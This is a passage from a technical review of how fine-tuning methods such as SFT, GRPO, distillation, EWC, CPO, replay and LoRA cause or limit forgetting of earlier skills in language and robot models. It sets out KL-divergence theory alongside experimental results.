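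They attribute the difference to GRPO's selective updates. GRPO makes no update when all of the sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, so questions that are already easy or still too hard don't change the model. SFT pushes the model toward the given answer every time, even if the question is far beyond the model's ability.

Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because REINFORCE also forgets little, even though it doesn't score answers against each other as GRPO does. But their test rules out only part of the explanation. With a reward of 1 or 0, REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer fails, so skipping those questions could still reduce forgetting. Lai and colleagues tried to use this idea by removing the questions that the model never answered correctly before training, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Removing them should have changed little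 if they produced no updates, but some probably became solvable later in training and would then have produced updates.

Their comparison has two other weaknesses. On questions about medical images, GRPO reached only 41%, compared with 62% for SFT, so GRPO may have retained more partly because it learned less. They also trained SFT with a learning rate ten times higher than RL's.

### The theorem behind RL's Razor

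Suppose a model answers a question correctly by algebra 15% of the time, correctly by geometry 5% of the time, and wrongly 80% of the time. *Rejection sampling* means drawing answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones. The remaining answers are 75% algebra and 25% geometry. *RL's Razor* proves that, of all policies that are always right, this mix diverges least from the original model.

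The proof is short. Let S be the set of correct answers, π0(S) their total probability under the reference policy, and π0(·|S) the rejection-sampled mix. For any policy π that gives only correct answers,

KL(π‖π0) = −ln π0(S) + KL(π‖π0(·|S)).

The first term is the same for every such policy, here ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The second term is zero only when π equals the mix. A model trained on a textbook that always uses geometry would also be right every time, but its divergence would be ln 20, or 3.0 nats. SFT moves the policy toward whatever examples it is given, while RL starts from the model's existing behaviour.

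Policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and GRPO, repeat small moves of this kind. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average REINFORCE update points in the same direction as a step of SFT on the policy's own correct answers. The theorem covers an idealised version that alternates two steps:

1. Discard the current policy's wrong answers, which gives the closest always-correct mix.
2. Fit the policy to that mix as closely as the network allows, by minimising KL(mix‖π).

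Repeating these steps converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among the always-correct policies that the network can represent. In the example, π* approaches the same policy as β goes to zero, so RL without a penalty would reach the same policy as RL with a vanishingly small one.

The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and a pass-or-fail reward. The network's policies must form an exponential family, a class in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and at least one of them must always be right. The second step must be exact, or its errors must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. As the paper acknowledges, neural networks don't generally form such a family. Two of the conditions also conflict if taken literally. Every policy in the class must give every answer some probability, so none can always be right unless every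 answer is right. Because of this conflict, the result can hold only as a limit.

The condition on the second step matters more in practice, since a single gradient step is far from a complete fit. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient of its success rate in tiny steps. The gradient raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so algebra becomes more common relative to geometry. When the model is right 99% of the time, algebra makes up about 97% of its correct answers instead of 75%. The model's divergence from π0 is then 1.74 nats, while the smallest possible at that success rate is 1.54. Plain policy gradient therefore tends toward nearby solutions but doesn't reach the nearest one, and it makes the model's correct answers less varied.

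If algebra and geometry had started out equally common, they would have stayed equally common. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) relies on this kind of symmetry in a theory of simple classifiers. In that theory, SFT causes forgetting even when every example is correct, because it also trains the classifier to match the examples' arbitrary preferences among correct answers. The RL objective doesn't encourage those preferences, and fitting them can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

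How much a model forgets during SFT should then depend on how closely the training examples resemble its own answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used worked answers from Qwen3-32B to train a smaller model of the same family and a Gemma model from another developer. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the smaller Qwen model, which even beat the RL-trained models on one difficult science test.

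One of Chen and colleagues' results does not fit the theory well. In their Self-SFT method, the initial model writes five answers to each question before training begins, and SFT uses the correct ones. This is rejection sampling from π0, so by the theorem no other data with only correct answers could be closer to π0. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger Llama's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. KL(π0‖π) was about 39 nats for Self-SFT and 4 for GRPO.

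The policy evidently didn't end up at the mix its data represented. It probably fitted accidental features of the particular answers it saw, which can easily happen with repeated passes over the same data at a high learning rate. Generating new answers at the start of each pass prevented most of the forgetting, and the model still learned the new task at least about as well as with ordinary SFT. Using data close to the initial policy's outputs may therefore not be enough, but refreshing the data occasionally can be, and this takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

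### The target of each divergence

The usual intuition about KL divergence suggests that RL should forget more than SFT. Let π* be the ideal policy, with both old and new skills. SFT on examples from π* would minimise KL(π*‖π), while RL with a penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), which penalises π less for lacking some of the behaviours of π*.

Chen and colleagues examined this in a simulation where two bell curves on a line represent old and new behaviour. When the policy was a single bell curve, the intuition held. Once its overlap with the new behaviour had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective. When the policy instead had two curves, one already covering the old behaviour, the SFT objective reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while the RL objective moved the spare curve to the new behaviour and left the other mostly unchanged.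 They argue that language models resemble the second case because they already have many distinct behaviours. RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was further away, and *RL Forgets!* reports a benchmark on which RL training leads to the loss of earlier skills.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the two-curve case mathematically. Suppose the ideal mixture contains a share α of old behaviour, and the policy currently gives it a share b. SFT trains only on new examples, so it minimises KL(new‖π). If the two behaviours don't overlap, the part of this loss that depends on b is

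ln[1/(1 − b)],

which is smallest when b is zero. SFT therefore drives out the old behaviour completely, even if the policy already represents it perfectly. RL minimises KL(π‖mixture), where the corresponding part is

b·ln(b/α) + (1 − b)·ln[(1 − b)/(1 − α)].

This is smallest at b = α, so RL keeps the right share.

The outcomes differ because only the RL target contains old behaviour. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes neither outcome, since KL(mixture‖π) is also smallest at b = α, and KL(π‖new) is infinite unless b is zero. If a tenth of the SFT examples show old behaviour, the best policy for SFT shows it a tenth of the time.

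In KL-penalised RL, the old behaviour enters the target through π0, so the analysis doesn't explain why RL forgets little without a penalty, the case *RL's Razor* studied. The analysis also has no prompts. A real language model can respond differently to a chemistry question and a request for computer code, so learning new answers to one need not displace answers to the other. The analysis best describes the loss of one way of responding to a prompt in favour of another. It mostly leaves out incidental loss through shared weights. The nearest equivalent in the analysis is a small pull on the old curve from the new one, which shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations.

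### The role of the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and recent experiments suggest that it accounts for much of the forgetting that researchers had blamed on off-policy data. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several published comparisons with gentler settings for SFT. One was Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge, where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget the most. In the rerun, SFT learned more than in the original experiment, matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

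In another comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Lowering the learning rate and batch size for SFT reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but left its score on old tasks 9.27 points higher. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the drop was about one question. Researchers who chose settings by the new task's score alone would have picked the run that did worse on the old tasks.

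Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested on-policy data more directly through *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. Distillation lets researchers change only who writes the text, whereas comparisons between SFT and RL also change the objective, the source of feedback and often the learning rate. The student writes the answers in the on-policy version, and the teacher writes them in the off-policy version. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using both versions, both directions of KL divergence between student and teacher, and two learning rates.

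At the lower learning rate, 0.00001, average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether training was on-policy or off-policy. The best average accuracy on the new tasks was 72% on-policy and 73% off-policy. With KL(teacher‖student), students learned equally well at both rates, so the higher rate caused more forgetting without improving learning. KL(student‖teacher) was much less reliable, with accuracy between 35% and 72%.

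Noise is one likely reason for the learning rate's effect. Each update has a consistent part, which improves performance on the new task, and a random part, which depends on the examples in the batch. Near the starting point, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights. Taking five times as many steps at a fifth of the learning rate keeps the total consistent movement the same but cuts the random part's contribution to the divergence to about a fifth. None of these experiments tested this explanation. Piskorz and colleagues also kept the number of steps at 150, so their lower rate meant less movement overall.

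Their result contradicts *RL's Razor* less directly than it may seem to. In RL, the policy's own outputs determine which correct answers become more likely, and therefore which solution the policy approaches. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities are the target whichever model generates the text, so the student moves toward the same teacher either way. The study is good evidence that training a model on its own text doesn't protect it from forgetting, but it can't show whether RL tends to find closer solutions than SFT on outside data. The students also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most answers were short. In one test with longer mathematical reasoning, on-policy text with KL(student‖teacher) gave the best accuracy, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

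Joshi and colleagues' result is the more serious challenge, because they closed the gap in comparisons that others used as evidence for on-policy data. However, *RL's Razor* also varied the learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT, and its best SFT runs still forgot more than RL. The examples in that experiment came from quite different models, so learning from them may have required a larger change in behaviour. Even lower learning rates might have narrowed the gap.

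A learning rate low enough to preserve old skills is also hard to choose, because designers have to test those skills while tuning and can protect only the ones they think to test. If RL preserves old skills over a wider range of settings than SFT, it has a practical advantage even if well-tuned SFT can match RL.

### On-policy distillation from the model itself

RL gives one score for a whole answer, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. Several methods try to combine that detailed feedback with on-policy data by using the model as its own teacher. In *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), the student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also sees a worked example. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the student's answer.

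Joshi and colleagues found SDFT less sensitive to its settings than SFT, but aggressive settings caused forgetting with both methods. When they trained a model on science and then on tool use, SFT with gentle settings in the second stage retained science and general skills about as well as SDFT.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, report worse results for a related method, SDPO, whose teacher is given feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned the first two faster than GRPO, reaching 56% on competition mathematics against GRPO's 45%. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, just above the original 33%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each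 step, the model collapsed during the third task and never recovered. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

They also prove why such a teacher can pull the policy further than necessary. Among policies with the same success rate as the one SDPO's teacher would produce, one has the smallest divergence from π0. The teacher's policy exceeds that minimum by its KL divergence from this closest policy, summed over all the tokens the teacher's policy writes. In the example with algebra and geometry, a teacher that has just been shown a geometric solution will favour geometry, although the student usually succeeds by algebra. If the student ended up always using geometry, the extra divergence would be ln 4, about 1.4 nats. The teacher gives feedback on the student's own outputs, but the content of that feedback depends on what the teacher has been shown. The theorem covers only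 divergence, so it predicts more forgetting only to the extent that divergence causes forgetting.

The failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment may be specific to SDPO or to its settings. SDFT's teacher sees different information, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same sequence of tasks with equally careful tuning. Piskorz and colleagues did find some benefits from on-policy distillation. Students that trained on their own text did 10–15% better on a harder version of the arithmetic game, although this lead did not reliably last through later RL. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students that trained on their own text and minimised KL(student‖teacher) mostly kept answering in English, while the others switched to Spanish almost completely.

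### Similar drift, different forgetting

Two policies can drift almost equally far from π0 and forget very different amounts. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* reports such a case. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with deliberately harsh SFT, which made the model worse at mathematics and lowered its average score on two other tests by 6.4 points. This damaged model was then the teacher for a student that trained on short continuations of the student's own text. The student beat its teacher on all three tests and lost only 1.6 points on the two non-mathematics tests. The measured drift from the original model was 0.01093 for the teacher and 0.01092 for the student. The RL-trained model from the same study drifted by 0.01098 and forgot almost nothing.

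The paper measured drift by comparing the words in the models' outputs, which can miss large changes in probability. The result therefore shows that a crude measure of drift can fail to predict forgetting, but it does not directly test KL divergence. A mild SFT run in the same experiments raised mathematics accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with no average loss on the other tests, which fits the findings about gentle settings.

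Chen and colleagues measured KL(π0‖π) on 100 examples per task. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but between the two kinds of SFT, less divergence did not always mean less forgetting. After training on general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 nats and a loss of 14.0 points with Self-SFT, compared with 9.2 nats and 11.9 points with ordinary SFT. Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weak correlation, because divergences on the arithmetic game reached over 1,200 nats, far more than on the other tasks, without correspondingly greater forgetting.

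*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for a better predictor of forgetting inside the network by measuring how much fine-tuning damages *circuits*, groups of attention heads that together carry out a skill. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, SFT learned faster than RL but damaged more of the original circuits and caused more forgetting. The difference in speed makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a model that has changed less will usually have less circuit damage.

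## Measuring closeness on old tasks or on the new one

The usual KL penalty in RL compares the policy with its reference only on prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. A model trained on chemistry could stay close to its reference on every chemistry question and still answer history questions differently. KL on the new task predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*, so divergence on the new task and on other prompts must often rise together, but limiting the first doesn't guarantee a limit on the second.

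When a model predicts labels or tokens, divergence on old inputs can exactly equal forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the old task. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) considers a model whose probabilities on task A, p_A, match the true frequencies of the answers. Training on task B changes them to p_B. The standard training loss is the average of −ln p over the correct answers, so the loss on task A rises by the average of ln(p_A/p_B), which is KL(p_A‖p_B).

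The rise in loss on task A depends on which inputs the designers use. On the original training examples, it reflects both lost knowledge and the forgetting of memorised details, while on fresh examples it reflects only lost knowledge. These two effects can have opposite signs, because a model can forget memorised details and still get better at the task.

The same approach can be used to calculate how much loss is unavoidable when two tasks conflict. Suppose the answer is always yes in task A and always no in task B, and the input doesn't show which task it belongs to. The best single model assigns each answer a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2 on both tasks. Naming the task in the prompt makes this loss avoidable.

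### A bound on lost reward

RL measures success by reward instead of by prediction loss. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo and colleagues prove that a small old-task KL also limits how much reward a policy can lose. Let π0 be the policy frozen at the end of the old task and π the policy after more training. B is the largest difference in reward between two answers to the same old-task prompt, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. K is the mean KL(π0‖π) per token, measured on old-task prompts and on answers that π0 writes. Then

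loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B·√(H·K/2).

The proof has four steps:

1. For a single prompt, take the *total variation* between the two policies, which is the most that their probabilities can differ on any set of answers. Their average rewards differ by at most B times this amount.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation to √(KL/2), where the KL divergence is between the two distributions over whole answers.
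3. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the divergence over whole answers is the sum of the token divergences, or H·K on average.
4. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the bound also holds across all the old-task prompts.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, answers have up to 500 tokens, and K is 0.0001 nats. The divergence over a whole answer is then 0.05 nats, and the bound is √0.025, or about 0.16. A model that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least 64% of the time.

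The bound quickly stops being useful, because it reaches 1 at 0.004 nats per token, and a bound of 1 doesn't rule out the model losing everything. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, answers could run to 2,048 tokens, and at that length the bound reaches 1 at about 0.001 nats per token. A large divergence also doesn't imply forgetting, since a model that starts opening every answer with a different phrase may diverge a lot without getting anything wrong.

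The direction of the divergence matters less here than the choice of prompts. Total variation is symmetric, so KL(π‖π0) on old-task prompts would give a similar bound, averaged over answers sampled from π. Measuring the KL on new-task prompts instead is harder to justify. If a tenth of the new training prompts come from the old task, the old-task KL can be at most ten times the new-task KL, but if none do, this argument gives no bound.

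### Five tasks in sequence

Luo and colleagues tested new-task KL by training Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on five tasks in turn: medical images, finding a route through a map, mathematics with diagrams, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets published between May and October 2025. Lai and colleagues, who had found little forgetting with RL, used datasets two to seven years older than their model. The model may already have seen similar material, which could make those skills easier to keep.

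The table gives average percentage accuracy across the five tasks. "When trained" means each task's accuracy just after the model trained on it, and "at the end" means its accuracy after the model trained on all five. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. CPO, the researchers' own method, adds protection for old tasks to GSPO.

| Method | 4B: when trained | 4B: at the end | 2B: when trained | 2B: at the end |
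|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with new-task KL | 58.7 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 49.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 53.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.5% before this training, and every method raised that average. On routes, however, GRPO without a penalty lowered the score from 21% to 15%. SFT ended at 40.3% overall, but it trained on answers without worked reasoning, so it is a poor comparison for RL.

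The researchers conclude that new-task KL restricts learning without reliably improving retention. The penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points in the larger model and lowered it by 2.0 in the smaller one. They don't report a run with the penalty for their 8-billion-parameter model, so the evidence that its effect on retention is inconsistent comes from two comparisons, both at β = 0.04.

Their figures also support a more favourable reading of new-task KL. The drop between "when trained" and "at the end" shrank from 10.9 points to 6.5 in the larger model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the smaller one. New-task KL coincided with less forgetting at both sizes, but the smaller model learned so much less that it still finished behind, and it also had less to forget.

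Almost all of the larger model's gain from the penalty came from routes, where final accuracy rose from 15% to 33%. A route counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of ten-step routes, but only 35% if its accuracy per step falls to 90%. The score is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the policy, and one task like this can change the average substantially.

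### From old-task KL to elastic weight consolidation

Designers who no longer have the old task's data can't compute its KL directly, but they can approximate it as a penalty on changes to the weights. The divergence KL(π0‖π) is zero at the starting weights and can't go below zero, so its slope there is also zero. For small changes, the first term that matters is quadratic:

old-task KL ≈ ½ Σ Fij·Δi·Δj,

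where Δi is the change in weight i and the sum runs over all pairs of weights. F is the *Fisher information matrix*. To compute Fij, take the derivatives of ln π(a) with respect to weights i and j, multiply them, and average the product over old-task inputs and the actions that π0 takes there. A weight has a large Fii if changing it slightly would change the old behaviour a lot.

The full matrix is far too big to store, since a model with 4 billion weights would need 16 billion billion entries. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) keeps only the diagonal and trains on

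new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fi·(θi − θi*)²,

where θi is the current value of a weight, θi* its value after the old task, and λ the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and compared the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. They derived it from Bayesian inference, by approximating the posterior over the weights after the old task with a bell curve whose precision is the Fisher diagonal.

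EWC needs old data only once, to estimate the Fisher values from squared gradients. For image classifiers, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate. Ordinary EWC computes these gradients on fixed inputs and labels, but the Fisher matrix for a language model's KL on the old task requires gradients on tokens sampled from the old policy.

The two-weight game shows what the approximations lose. The agent's behaviour in FAR depends on w1 + w2. Both weights start at 2, and all four entries of the FAR Fisher matrix are about 0.018. The table compares the policy that RL on CLOSE produced with the one that is good at both FAR and CLOSE.

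| Final weights | True KL in FAR | Quadratic approximation | Diagonal only, as in EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 2 (skill lost) | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| −3 and 7 (skill kept) | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

The quadratic approximation is much too low for the first policy, because it assumes small changes and a weight has moved by 5. The diagonal version is worse. It ignores that the two changes cancel, so it gives the policy that kept the skill twice the penalty of the one that lost it. This may be one reason EWC scored only about half as much in NetHack as cloning replay, which measured the old behaviour directly.

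### Protecting the weights that moved most

Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), by Luo and colleagues, avoids even the single pass over old data by using the distance each weight moved while the model was learning a task as a rough estimate of its Fisher value. In a policy-gradient method, each update to a weight is proportional to the derivative of ln π with respect to that weight, multiplied by how good the answer was. The Fisher value is the average square of the same derivative, so weights with high Fisher values should tend to move further.

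After each task, CPO ranks the weights in each block of the network by how far they moved and adds the top 2.5% (10% for the smallest model) to a protected set. In later tasks, the loss includes 100 times the protected weights' average absolute change since the end of the previous task.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO lost only 2.4 points between training on each task and the end of the sequence, compared with 14.1 for GSPO, and it learned new tasks about as well as GSPO did. Over half of its lead in final accuracy came from the routes task. KL(π0‖π) on the earlier tasks was also much lower with CPO, and the gap grew as training moved through more tasks. On 11 other tests of images and text, the original model averaged 59.5%, GSPO 50.9% and CPO 64.3%. However, CPO did worse than the original model on a test of real-world spatial understanding, falling from 68% to 49%.

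These results strongly support the method, but they give less support to its derivation. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, barely above GSPO's 55.9%, so movement does identify weights worth protecting. But the theory leads to a penalty on squared changes, and a version of CPO with that penalty reached only 57.4%. According to the researchers, a squared penalty permits small changes to many weights, which add up, while a penalty on absolute changes keeps most protected weights almost still.

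The proof that movement tracks the Fisher values also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This should weaken the link between large gradients and large movements. The main comparisons include neither EWC nor a direct penalty on old-task KL, so they don't show how much accuracy the approximation loses.

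CPO also doesn't protect the pretrained policy during the first task, because the protected set is still empty, so a designer who fine-tunes only once gets no protection from it. From the second task onward, the penalty measures changes from the latest checkpoint, so the policy can gradually drift from the original, much as it can when designers keep resetting the reference in a KL penalty.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

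If old data are available, designers can keep training on them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, then used PPO to maximise a reward model's score, with a KL penalty for diverging from the demonstration-trained model on customers' prompts. People preferred the results, but performance on several standard language tests fell. The researchers called this an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use models that were more capable but less aligned.

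Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the objective:

reward − β·ln(π/πSFT) + γ·(log-probability of pretraining text),

where πSFT is the SFT model and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
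| Reasoning about passages (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining text recovered most of the loss in reading comprehension and translation but little of the loss on DROP. It barely changed how much people liked the model's answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining text, used GPT-3 as the reference, and raised β as high as 2, 100 times the default. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, a γ of 20 or more restored the scores on both datasets.

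This is the most direct evidence that staying close on new prompts can fail to preserve old skills, though it comes from one small model and two tests. Supervised training had probably damaged the skills before RL began, since the SFT model of that size scored 37 on SQuAD, while GPT-3 scored 52. So the penalty would have had to restore abilities as well as preserve them, which is harder.

The KL penalty was still necessary when the pretraining text was included. People rated the model poorly at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This is probably because the KL penalty keeps answers to customers' prompts within the range where the reward model is reliable, which training on web pages doesn't do. The extra text also doubled the training time at the setting the researchers chose. When they trained the small model for twice as many episodes, its scores on both tests fell slightly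 below GPT-3's despite the pretraining text.

### Self-generated replay

Most developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues have the model generate its own. They give a frozen copy only the token that marks the start of a text and let it continue. Even the instruction-tuned Llama from their Verilog experiment, which normally answers users, produced text that looked like pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. This method doesn't require collecting prompts or storing old examples.

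There are two ways to use this text. One is ordinary next-token training, which raises the probability of each token in it. The other penalises KL(π0‖π) at each position, comparing all possible next tokens. On text written by π0, the two have the same gradient on average, because

KL(π0‖π) = average of ln π0 − average of ln π,

with both averages taken over π0's text. Training can't change the first average, and the second is what next-token training maximises.

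Next-token training on text sampled from the frozen model is much noisier than a KL penalty. Suppose the frozen model continues a sentence with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the current model does too. The gradient of the KL penalty is then zero. Next-token training raises the score for "yes" by 0.3 when the sampled text has "yes" and lowers it by 0.7 when it has "no". These updates cancel over many samples, but in a small batch they still change the policy.

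The difference is larger when the text comes from elsewhere. In their Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues also replayed pretraining data from OLMo 3, a different language model. The KL penalty worked as well with this text as with Llama's own, but next-token training on it caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is probably because next-token training teaches Llama the new text, while the KL penalty only keeps Llama's predictions about that text the same. The KL penalty therefore depends less on finding the right data. In another test, with a 205-million-parameter model and data that matched its pretraining, next-token training was only slightly worse than the KL penalty.

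Replay is also an alternative to the low learning rates that Joshi and colleagues recommend for SFT. In Marek and colleagues' small models, a low learning rate reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps to reach the same performance on the new language. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high rate and forget little. By default, the replay batches were a quarter the size of the new-task batches, which limited the extra computation.

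Most of the evidence comes from small models and supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Text that starts from an opening marker may contain few conversations, so it may do little to preserve behaviour that the model learned after pretraining, such as refusing a request. The Verilog experiment didn't test such behaviour.

Sometimes the training process itself provides the old inputs. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains language-model agents for tasks such as customer service. The same model chooses actions, criticises them and revises them in response. The researchers only prompted the model to revise, relying on an ability it already had. As training continued, the model got worse at following such prompts, and in every run the score eventually collapsed to zero. A KL penalty toward the initial model, measured on the prompts for revising actions and for updating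 predictions, prevented the collapse.

Hong and colleagues used KL(π‖π0), the opposite direction from replay. This fits the point that the choice of inputs can matter more than the direction. However, training for longer brought little further improvement, so by default they left the penalty out and stopped training before the collapse. They don't report whether a penalty on the ordinary task prompts would also have worked.

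### When new-task KL can stand in for old-task KL

New-task KL can predict forgetting well but still be a poor way to prevent it. In the two-weight game, training on CLOSE changes only w1, so the KL in CLOSE perfectly predicts the KL in FAR. But a penalty in CLOSE, such as kickstarting, can protect FAR only by limiting what the agent learns in CLOSE. The results of *RL's Razor* and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* are therefore compatible, and the sharp fall in learning that came with new-task KL in the 2-billion-parameter model is roughly what we would expect from the game.

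Wang and colleagues include the prediction in their theory as an empirical assumption, and only for policies that do equally well on the new task. A designer choosing between two sets of correct training answers, or between two runs that reached the same accuracy, can still reasonably prefer the one with less new-task KL. But the same divergence may not cause equal forgetting across old skills, since some may share far more weights with the new task than others.

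New-task KL is most likely to be enough when the training prompts are varied and include many of the old skills, or when training is light enough that the policy barely changes. It is also the right measure when the aim is to keep a reward model reliable, because the policy exploits the reward model on the prompts where it is rewarded. It is least reliable for narrow training, long sequences of different tasks, and behaviour that the new prompts never bring out.

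A designer who finds an old-task penalty impractical can still measure the old-task KL during training. This takes a modest set of old prompts, answers that the frozen model generates once, and an occasional pass of both models over those answers. Unlike a benchmark score, this measurement can reveal drift before any answers become wrong. It covers only the skills the prompts represent, so adding text that the frozen model generates without a prompt would help catch changes the designer didn't think to look for.

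## Limiting and averaging changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation and CPO let training change any weight but penalise movement in the important ones. Designers can also restrict which changes are possible before training, or train without restrictions and then move the weights part of the way back. Neither of these approaches requires old data. But weight change is an indirect measure of change in behaviour, and in *RL's Razor* it was a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL divergence.

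### Low-rank adapters

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W0. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes W0, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W = W0 + BA.

The matrix A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, where r is the *rank*, and the matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. If the matrix W0 has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, designers can add BA to W0, so the finished model is no slower than the original.

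A rank-r adapter responds to only r directions in the layer's input, so it leaves the layer's output unchanged for any input with no component along them. This limits the variety of changes but not their size. Even a single direction can spoil every answer if the adapter's weights are large and most inputs have some component along it.

A KL penalty can still help when fine-tuning trains only an adapter. The OpenVLA experiments in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* used this setup, and the penalty halved the number of steps the robot needed.

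### Robots that learn tasks in sequence

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large robot models on one task after another, using GRPO and rank-32 adapters but no method designed to prevent forgetting. Their main model, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT, finished with average success rates of 81%, 93% and 90% on three sets of simulated tasks. A model trained on all the tasks together reached 86%, 96% and 91%.

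The robot forgot almost nothing, as success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 and 1.0 points in the first two sets and rose by 2.4 in the third. Success on tasks outside the training sequence rose by 3 to 6 points. Elastic weight consolidation also kept forgetting low, but the robot learned less with it and reached only 66% on the first set.

The researchers then removed each of the three main components in turn, using the first set of tasks. Before training, the large model succeeded 57% of the time on the tasks it was about to learn and 52% on the others.

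| Version | Final success | Forgetting, points | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, RL and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| SFT instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Small model (12 million parameters) | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |

The SFT result shows that an adapter alone doesn't prevent forgetting. The figure for the small model understates the damage, because that model barely learned its tasks and so had little to forget. It had started at about 67%.

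Hu and colleagues suggest that large models have many directions in which the weights can move without affecting old skills. They estimated how strongly moving the weights along the new task's gradient would affect old behaviour, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. They scaled each estimate by that model's largest Fisher value, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

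The low rank of the adapter is probably not the main reason LoRA helped. With a rank of 512, the changes had nearly as many independent directions as in full fine-tuning, but forgetting was still only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning changed some layers much more than others. It also changed the weights about ten times as much in total as LoRA did, by a standard measure of matrix size, which seems at least as good an explanation. Full fine-tuning also left the robot far worse than before on the tasks it was training on, so that run may have become unstable, which a lower learning rate might have prevented.

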